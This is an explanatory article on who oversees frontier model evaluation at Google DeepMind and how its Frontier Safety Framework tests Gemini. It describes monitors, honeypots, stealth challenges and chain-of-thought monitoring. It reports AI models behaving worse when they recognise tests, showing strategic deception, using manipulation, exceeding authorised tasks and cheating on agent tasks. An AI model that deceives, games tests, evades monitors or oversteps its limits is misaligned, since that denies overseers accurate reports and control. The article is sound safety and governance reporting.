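# Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Rohin Shah: Who Oversees Frontier Model Evaluation at Google DeepMind

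## The three leaders and the councils that review their work

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops Gemini, the family of models behind the chatbot of the same name. Its researchers test those models for severe risks, and three people have led much of that work since 2024. Anca Dragan heads AI safety and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directs work on the safety and governance of the most advanced models. Rohin Shah leads the research team on existential risk, the danger that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Two internal councils review research and projects across the lab, including the work these three lead.

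### What an evaluation measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, used the term for a generation of models that the lab still expected and hoped would work across many kinds of media and handle tasks that need memory, planning and outside tools. Google now applies the term to the Gemini models it releases.

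In a dangerous capability evaluation, researchers test whether a model could enable severe harm, such as by helping to make a weapon. The lab's priorities in 2023 were biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In a propensity evaluation, researchers study how a model tends to behave, regardless of what it can do.

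Shah's team does both, and its work on sabotage illustrates the difference. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the team measures two capabilities, stealth, which is a model's ability to get past the systems that monitor it, and situational awareness, which is its grasp of its own circumstances. To learn whether a model would sabotage anything, the team sets up honeypots, situations that offer an opening for sabotage which a model without misaligned aims would be very unlikely to take. It builds them from real cases of the model in use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Gemini behaved worse when it recognised the evaluation, apparently because it took the exercise for a test of strategic skill. Shah and Farquhar expect honeypots to miss very competent schemers, though honeypots may still catch early ones.

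If testers have drawn out a model's full ability and it still cannot do a dangerous thing, how it tends to behave hardly matters. Good behaviour in a propensity test, however, is reassuring only to the extent that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

### Dafoe: from great-power peace to frontier AI

Dafoe came to the subject from the study of war. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*. He also developed statistical methods for drawing causal conclusions and taught the final methods course for doctoral students in political science. His Berkeley dissertation was about deterring terrorism, according to *Allan Dafoe* from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict. At Oxford he founded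 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that is now an independent non-profit. He also co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Dafoe's title at the lab has changed at least twice, which explains why public biographies differ. CSER's *Allan Dafoe*, an undated page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives an early one, lead of DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. In a biography dated 16 July 2024, Dafoe called himself Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, a page with a 2024 copyright line, gives the same title. The Oxford profile still uses it too, but that page is undated and probably old. By 2026 he had become Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, the title in GovAI's *Team*.

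Dafoe's newer title omits the word "safety", though this does not establish that anyone took work away from him. The 2024 biography is the clearest statement of what he was in charge of, which was "dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment, and mitigation protocols", together with strategy, policy and governance for frontier AI. GovAI's newer entry gives his title but does not list his duties. His direct responsibility for capability testing is therefore well documented for the middle of 2024 but less certain after that.

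### Shah: a researcher who runs a research team

Shah's route was more direct. He has been an AI safety researcher since 2017, according to Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By June 2023 he was at the lab, and he discussed its mood and his disagreements with other machine learning researchers in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. When he returned to the programme in 2026, 80,000 Hours introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Shah said the opinions he gave in that interview were his alone.

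The team he heads is now called the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). Shah and Farquhar call it the main group at the lab working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Besides evaluation, ASAT works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and on amplified oversight, helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. It also studies how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and how to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned. For most of its history the team avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems because it thought they took a great deal of effort and poorly resembled future risks. It has since changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that could soon speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other.

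### Dragan: from robots to language models

Dragan is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in human-robot interaction. She was also a staff research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Her appointment became public on 21 February 2024, when TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024) reported that she "will lead" the new organisation, AI Safety and Alignment. She may have started work somewhat earlier or later.

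At the time, TechCrunch raised doubts about Dragan's work on safety systems for Waymo, given the company's recent driving record, and about her plan to divide her time between the lab and Berkeley. The profile *Anca Dragan*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists her as an associate professor and as Director, AI Safety and Alignment.

The aims Dragan described to TechCrunch sound a good deal like her old field, in which a machine has to work out what the people around it want. She wanted models to understand human preferences better, recognise what they do not know and help people oversee them in an informed way. She also wanted them to withstand attacks and to reflect that human values differ and change.

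### The safety organisation of 2024

The new organisation combined existing teams and would expand into AGI safety, as WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported. It also had more immediate work to do on Gemini, which critics had faulted for producing deceptive content on request. TechCrunch listed bad medical advice, child safety and the amplification of bias among the organisation's near-term concerns.

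A proper account of the structure came six months later from Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They posted it on 20 August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical alignment work. At the top was the AI Safety and Alignment organisation, "led by Anca". It contained:

- the AGI Safety & Alignment team, for existential risk;
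- Gemini Safety, for the safety training of the current Gemini models;
- Voices of All in Alignment, for techniques that accommodate a plurality of values and viewpoints.

The AGI Safety & Alignment team had two groups. AGI Alignment covered subjects such as interpretability and oversight. Frontier Safety developed and ran the dangerous capability evaluations and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's published protocol for severe risks. That group had concentrated on misuse by people until then and was beginning to work on misalignment as well.

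The authors wrote that "the leadership team is Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe, and Dave Orr". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, was the executive sponsor. Dragan is therefore listed both as head of the whole organisation and as one of four leaders of a team inside it, while Shah and Dafoe are listed only as leaders of the team.

Shah and colleagues placed the team within Dragan's organisation and named its leaders together, without saying who led Frontier Safety and who led AGI Alignment. Dafoe's biography from the month before makes it likely that he led Frontier Safety, and Shah's research suggests that he led AGI Alignment. Both may well have reported to Dragan, but Shah and colleagues did not say so, and the policy and governance side of Dafoe's job may have been outside her organisation.

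The group was small for a company of Google's size. In the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries. That estimate excludes staff who worked on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

Dragan was not responsible for all of Google's testing either. In April 2024 the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the models are built. Other responsibility teams had just moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group, where he promised more investment in testing and evaluation. Shah and Farquhar write that much of the frontier safety work took place inside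 Shah's team in 2024, but that by July 2026 it involved "a huge number of teams across Google". The 2024 structure is therefore a poor guide to who does the testing now, though it is good evidence of how the three leaders' jobs fitted together at the time. Dragan and Shah still publish together under the lab's name, including a joint piece in September 2026 for the DeepMind Institute, the lab's outlet for essays on AGI.

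### The Responsibility and Safety Council

Judging by the available dates, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) appears to be the older of the two review bodies. In its October 2023 letter, Google DeepMind wrote that the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so it dates from 2018 or earlier. It predates the 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain that formed Google DeepMind. In a May 2022 post, the company described what seems to be the same body as a "multidisciplinary leadership group" that advises on projects (Google DeepMind, 2022).

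In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer since 2018, described an internal review committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and safety, security and policy specialists. They discussed how to widen the benefits of the technology, which research areas to change and which projects needed outside advice. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The lab had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but kept them in on the experts' advice. Low confidence turned out to be a useful sign that a protein has no fixed structure.

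In 2023, a Responsible Development and Innovation team first checked whether a proposed model might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the model's developers wrote a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment and updated it during development. Leading models also went through a suite of evaluations. The RSC then reviewed the assessment and test results, and recommended whether development or deployment should go ahead and on what conditions. This process sometimes led the lab to develop a new safeguard. The letter's example is SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

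According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page as of March 2026, the council evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. These company-wide commitments date from 2018, and Google has since revised them. Ibrahim co-chairs the council with Helen King, the vice president for responsibility.

### The AGI Safety Council

Legg leads the other body, the AGI Safety Council, which has a narrower focus on extreme risks from powerful AGI systems that do not exist yet. It was active by April 2025, when *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) said that it analyses AGI risk and best practices and recommends safety measures. Its founding date is harder to establish.

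According to the same post, the two councils work closely together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. Presumably Legg's council supplies the expertise on extreme risk, while the RSC continues its general review of everything the lab does. Both also have a role in the Frontier Safety Framework. Neither description makes clear how the councils would settle a disagreement.

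According to these accounts, both councils make recommendations, but neither has final approval over a release. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has that power. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, easily confused with Legg's council, in which Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advise on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

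Google DeepMind's public descriptions of the RSC and the AGI Safety Council name Ibrahim, King and Legg, but not Dragan, Dafoe or Shah. Dragan, Dafoe or Shah could still have served on the RSC, because it draws on a rotating set of senior leaders and the lab's descriptions identify only the people in charge.

The testers and reviewers are not very separate. Legg was executive sponsor of the team that ran the dangerous capability evaluations in 2024, and he leads the council that advises on extreme risk. He also wrote the April 2025 post with Dragan, Shah and their colleague Four Flynn. This gives the researchers easy access to someone senior who understands their results, but it also makes the review of their work less independent.

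## The Frontier Safety Framework and how Gemini is tested under it

Under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's staff check whether a model could enable severe harm and decide what to do about it. The lab issued the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026. Google handles more ordinary harms under other safety policies.

### The procedure, step by step

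Staff begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. For cyberattacks, they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Specialists then estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could take over, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

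The lab derives a Critical Capability Level (CCL) from the threat model. This is the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm without safeguards. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

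Researchers then run early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities related to a particular CCL. They set an alert threshold a little below the CCL, so that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous. Users will build tools that make a model more capable, so the testers try to give it similar tools and enough computing time. The lab runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

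When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Most plans combine security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who stole them could remove the safety training. Deployment measures make the released product harder to misuse, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing accounts. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk looks acceptable, the plan may simply move the alert threshold.

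A model that reaches the CCL itself also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. External release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the assessment.

### Who has to approve

In the current version, Google DeepMind does not name a body that must approve a response plan or identify the "governance function". In the earlier version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the plan, and gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so approval by one might have been enough. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how the lab applied the framework.

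Google DeepMind removed all three names from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Two months later, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, still listed the councils as approvers, citing version 2.0.

The councils may well still do this work. The Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, could also plausibly be the "governance function", but Google DeepMind does not say so in the framework.

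### What each version changed

Dragan, King and Dafoe presented the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. It covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. They thought models at the time did not pose these risks, and they aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025. The Frontier Safety team, which Dafoe probably led, coordinated the work.

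A post from that period, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, put the number of CCLs at seven. It also described the intended safety margin, under which a model's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) should be able to grow at least sixfold between tests without the model reaching a CCL.

Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025. It recommended a level of security for each CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND, and required a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a misuse CCL. It also added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The lab set two levels for this risk. It thought an automated monitor reading the model's chain of thought would be an adequate safeguard at the first level. A model at the second level could get around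 such a monitor, and the lab had not settled on a safeguard for that case. Shah and Farquhar say that Google DeepMind was the first company to put a section on misalignment in a framework of this kind.

This version also has the clearest record of who did what. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits Shah as one of five people who developed the update. It lists Dafoe and Dragan among the nine who led the effort, alongside Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive.

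Dragan also helped present version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. They also extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models with advanced ML R&D abilities, since a misaligned model could do damage inside the company without being released to the public.

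Version 3.0 also changed how some CCLs were defined. Under version 2.0, a model reached one of the cyber CCLs if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with expected harm at severe scale. It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from the CCL for accelerating AI research. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new definitions identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. That aim is reasonable, because attacks that need fewer resources do not always cause more harm, but an outsider can check a factor of ten more easily than an estimate of expected harm. The lab also dropped a sentence saying that a response plan might involve pausing deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were ready.

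Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but no safety case. One of the two TCLs so far covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition is almost word for word that of the first deceptive alignment level in version 2.0.

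The lab moved its main misalignment threshold into a lower category, but the threshold may now have more effect in practice. Version 3.0 described the misalignment levels as "illustrative only" and set no rule for accepting or rejecting the risk. Version 3.1 requires periodic risk assessments for a model that reaches the TCL, and these must also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. Version 3.1 also removes the second deceptive alignment level.

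The same update raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind published no list of contributors with version 3.1, so it is unclear what role each of the three leaders played in it.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety testing. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, where AI companies signed safety commitments.

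Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google wrote that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capability evaluations was "coming soon". Under this policy, the public could use a preview model for some time before seeing its full test results.

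In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The lab replied that it was meeting them, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had carried out safety checks on Gemini 2.5. The critics objected mainly to what Google had published and when, and the lab's reply mostly didn't address this, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish late.

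The delay also mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro was, along with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the first Gemini model to cross the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Google DeepMind later confirmed.

### Gemini 3 Pro, domain by domain

Google did better with the next generation, publishing a full FSF report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The lab concluded that the model was below every CCL, although it had crossed one alert threshold.

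| Domain | Main test | Result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert questioning and simulated misuse | Accurate answers that generally lacked the novelty or detail to help an attacker much | Below |
| Cyber | 12 hard single-skill challenges; 13 simulated full attacks | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 | Above |
| Harmful manipulation | Experiment with 610 people | More effective than printed arguments on most measures; no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below |
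| ML R&D | Five research engineering tasks | About twice the Gemini 2.5 score on two tasks, similar on the rest | Below |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 11 situational awareness and 4 stealth challenges | 3 of 11; 1 of 4 | None stated |

The report's text does not give the score for any alert threshold, so readers can tell whether the model reached a threshold but not how close it came.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each, and one success counted as a solution. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the reviewers counted them because they thought it could probably have succeeded the intended way. The comparison with older models is loose because Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools, including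 web search.

Because the old test had few unsolved challenges left, the decision depended on the 13 new ones, which each simulate a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. This is fairly good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled human attacker, who could take over whenever it got stuck.

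**CBRN.** Experts tried to extract information that would help an attacker with low to medium resources, and compared the answers with what they could find on the web. The model mostly saved time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but contained little new information. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades.

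The older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time the lab could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments. In between, the lab had adopted version 3.0 of the framework and recalibrated the threshold to follow real-world harm more closely. The new measure may be better, but the result does not mean the newer model had less knowledge. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

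**Harmful manipulation.** Participants in the UK either talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, or read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. In a separate test of propensity, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. The lab found no sign that this made it more effective, which is what the CCL measures.

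**ML R&D.** The tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take human engineers several hours each. The lab left out two of the seven because they need internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts per task and usually used the best one. It concluded from the low overall score that Gemini 3 Pro could neither replace a research team nor substantially accelerate AI progress. The second conclusion is shakier, because a model might speed researchers up considerably without being able to do their projects alone. Under the FSF, the lab may also use evidence of its own rate of progress, but the report's conclusion on acceleration relies on RE-Bench.

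**Misalignment.** In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer support agent and can process more tickets by breaking rules if it works out how to avoid the spot checks. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on these tests as its predecessors. But outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The lab's specialists accepted that this could affect users in rare cases. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was so poor at stealth and situational awareness, but this reason will weaken as models improve at both.

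The lab also checked whether people could follow the model's chain of thought, which its planned monitoring relies on. It rated 99.98% of the transcripts as comprehensible.

Some of this testing, including the full CBRN suite, the misalignment challenges and the outside evaluations, used a similar earlier version of the model. The lab relied on general capability tests to show that the final version was not materially different. Google has named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside evaluators, and also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access.

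### Choosing which models to assess

Google produces too many versions of Gemini to repeat all this for each one, since an experiment with 610 people takes time. Staff therefore need a quicker way to tell which versions to test more closely.

One aid is a single measure of overall capability. Members of Shah's team developed it with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It predicts the model's score as σ(a(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Researchers fit these numbers to many results at once, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

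The measure now underlies Epoch's public capabilities index. Shah and Farquhar write that they wanted it mainly to show whether AI progress was speeding up, but also found it useful for sorting models by how much assessment they need. The second use fits version 3.1 of the framework, under which staff look at general benchmark results before deciding whether a new model version needs the full set of dangerous capability tests. They can do the same for models behind the frontier.

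An overall score can hide uneven progress. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard cyber challenges as its predecessors, but its stealth results barely changed. The score can help staff decide where to look first, but they still need the specialised tests to find out what a model can do.

### The Gemini 4 report

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one full report, the one on Gemini 3 Pro. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first model of the next generation on 30 September as "rolling out soon". On 13 October Dragan and the computer security researcher Raluca Ada Popa published Google's account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

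Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a wider scope than the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its CBRN chapter assesses the model against the CCL and the new TCL separately, and runs to about ten pages, up from roughly three. The chapter also has its own section on whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, which the Gemini 3 Pro report covered mostly in an appendix.

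The Argon report also discusses safeguards at greater length. One section covers AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it is misaligned. Another covers trusted access, under which a company gives vetted users model capabilities that it withholds from the public.

On 28 October Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the lab treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If Carbon shares Argon's training run, it would need a new full assessment only if its gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Cyber is the obvious area to check because Gemini models had been above the cyber alert threshold since 2025.

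### An outside assessment

A GovAI researcher reviewed the current framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Dafoe founded GovAI, so the reviewer is not a complete outsider, but the piece gives the reviewer's own opinion and is quite critical in places.

The reviewer considered version 3.1 an improvement overall because TCLs prompt the company to act before a risk becomes severe, the higher security standard addresses the growing threat from insiders, and the process is easier to follow. The reviewer also welcomed that Google DeepMind kept a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate ones to satisfy regulators.

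The criticisms are about how much the company leaves to its own judgment. It promises to involve outside experts "as needed", without saying when, in what role or with what information. It does not explain how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm, although that is the only difference between the TCL and the CCL. The reviewer called the stealth and situational awareness TCL "notably vague" and arguably the most important one to get right, and asked which tests would show that a model had reached it.

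The new section on governance, which is only three sentences long, fared worst. In it, Google DeepMind says it has allocated responsibilities and set up escalation procedures, but doesn't say who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Its main competitors disclose more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether to go ahead, and the decision then goes to the board and an independent trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

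## What the three leaders say about assessing frontier models

Shah is more comfortable than the GovAI reviewer with leaving decisions to judgment, provided that well-informed outsiders can check them. He argued for this approach in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and released in 2026. Dragan and Dafoe have mostly written about evaluation with colleagues, so their personal views are harder to identify.

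### Testing before release

Many people in AI safety want companies to finish testing a model before releasing it to the public. Shah thinks this helps less than it seems to, at least for dangerous capabilities. A company wants to launch a finished model as soon as it can, so if the tests must come first, the people designing them have a reason to make them quick. His team can ask for more time, but not unlimited time.

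He also thinks the benefit is small, because capabilities grow fairly smoothly. Researchers who tested the previous model, or ran the tests a month ago, already have a decent idea of what the new one can do. If they set the alert threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, a model that was under the threshold last month is unlikely to be dangerous now. Scores on the capability measure that Shah's team developed with Epoch AI are consistent with this. When he spoke, they had risen in roughly a straight line since 2020.

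Misalignment is another of his reasons. A misaligned model could probably do more harm inside the company, where it may have many permissions, than as a public product with no access to its own weights. A test before public release may come too late to prevent that harm.

Wiblin asked whether a new model might suddenly be far more capable, or far more "evil". Shah thought a sudden leap in capability was unlikely. Even if AI dramatically sped up AI research, he expected progress to stay gradual relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, though it would be fast in calendar time. If a month brought a year's worth of progress, a month-old test would be much less useful, and the lab would have to measure its safety buffer in computing power and labour instead of weeks.

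Bad tendencies, by contrast, depend on the details of post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and small changes there can have big effects. Shah thinks that if the argument for a model's safety relies on its good behaviour, the lab has to test that behaviour before launch. Google DeepMind already runs these tests for present-day harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or inciting violence. Shah said the company would not launch a model with sufficiently bad results.

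### The evidence from 2026

Shah's point about tendencies has held up well. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. If OpenAI had relied on its tests of an earlier Astra model, it could have missed the problem. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

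In December the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two models come from different generations, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so the figures don't show why the rates differ. They do show that two Gemini models can behave very differently. The pre-launch tests Shah described concern harmful content, so a model could pass them and still cheat on most of its tasks.

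Shah's argument about capabilities looks less secure. After a series of misalignment incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that she finds it "hard to confidently bound risk even over a horizon of months". She means the risk of losing control of AI, which depends on behaviour as well as capability, so this does not refute Shah directly. But a safety buffer only works if someone can roughly bound how much will change before the next test. Gemini 3 Pro's jump on the hard cyber challenges shows how much a specific skill can improve in one generation. A wide buffer could absorb a jump like that, but Google doesn't publish enough for outsiders to tell how wide its buffers are.

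Shah's view fits most of the Frontier Safety Framework. The alert thresholds provide his buffer, and later versions of a model can often skip the full assessment. His view fits less well with the full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, which creates the deadline he thinks makes tests worse. There is still a reasonable case for that assessment, because capabilities are most likely to jump with a new generation.

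The framework fits Shah's view of behaviour less well. He thinks a model's tendencies are what can change abruptly, but the framework's thresholds, including the one for misalignment, are all levels of capability.

### Why Shah distrusts commitments

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a company's promise to take some action now and keep taking it in the future. He thinks safety research moves too fast for such promises. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers and blog posts to pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, hoping to make the model better at helping with alignment research.

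Opinion has since reversed, and Shah would now rather filter this material out. A model that reads a lot about malicious AI may learn to behave that way, and a misaligned model could use what it read about planned safeguards to evade them. A company that had committed to the earlier idea would now have to follow a bad policy.

Shah also doubts that commitments bind anyone. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's framework, used the word "commit" freely. Shah thought this was a mistake and that Anthropic was right to soften the language in later versions. After the recording, Anthropic mostly dropped the word in its third version. Critics called Google's first framework weak partly because it avoided the word, but Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. He finds Google's statements easier to trust than Anthropic's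 or OpenAI's because Google is "very paranoid" about what it promises. Google still faced a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro despite this caution.

Wiblin replied that commitments can protect a company from later temptation and help rivals coordinate. They also give outsiders something definite to campaign for, since it is hard to hold a company to a general promise to do the right thing. He suggested that some promises are broad enough to last, such as a promise to give access to any evaluator that meets reasonable requirements.

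Shah had more sympathy for promises of that kind but thought they could still backfire. Material from CBRN tests is itself dangerous, and many outside evaluators probably have weaker information security than Google. Sharing more could also leak advances in how to build powerful models. He would rather judge companies by what they are doing now.

The pretraining example is a good argument against promising to use a particular research technique. It is a weaker argument against promises about procedure, such as publishing test results by launch day, because those don't depend on which technique researchers currently favour. Anthropic's retreat can also support Wiblin's side, because everyone could see the company had backed out of its promise once that promise was in writing.

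### Who should check the companies

Shah would trust people more than written rules, including people outside the company. He wants outside evaluators to have reasonable access, spend a lot of time on the details and publish their findings, probably with some redactions. They could gain the knowledge to make nuanced judgments without sharing employees' biases. Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose specialists are in constant contact with the commercial banks they monitor, and Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted.

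Shah was unsure whether it was politically feasible. In the meantime, he favoured detailed scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran, apparently in about half his working time. Shah wasn't sure AI Lab Watch was useful yet, but he thought companies might compete to do well on a scorecard if they came to accept it as fair. He named work on scorecards as one of the top two things he would do if he had to change careers.

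Outside checks matter partly because Shah's team cannot stop a launch. Its role is advisory, and Pichai can overrule its recommendations. Shah objected to the idea that safety staff need a veto, because he thinks it casts them as the company's adversaries. He says the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, since changing one part of a model may interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. He still advises outsiders to treat the company as apathetic and to explain exactly what they want and why it won't damage anything else. His account may well be accurate, but it is also a good reason to want a check that does not depend on the company's priorities.

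Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that they have little to verify. Companies don't make standard claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. She wants the evidence to be public so that standards can develop. Shah's auditors would avoid part of this problem by using expert judgment, but the public would then have to trust their judgment as well as the company's. Google now faces this issue in practice because it has agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

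### What a safety report is for

Wiblin also raised Zvi Mowshowitz's criticisms of the Gemini 3 Pro report. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thought Google was holding back inconvenient information. The report compared the model's persuasiveness with that of older models but gave no absolute measure. It gave little detail about the newer cyber test, on which the conclusion largely depended. He also suspected that the standard for dangerous CBRN knowledge rose whenever a model got close to it.

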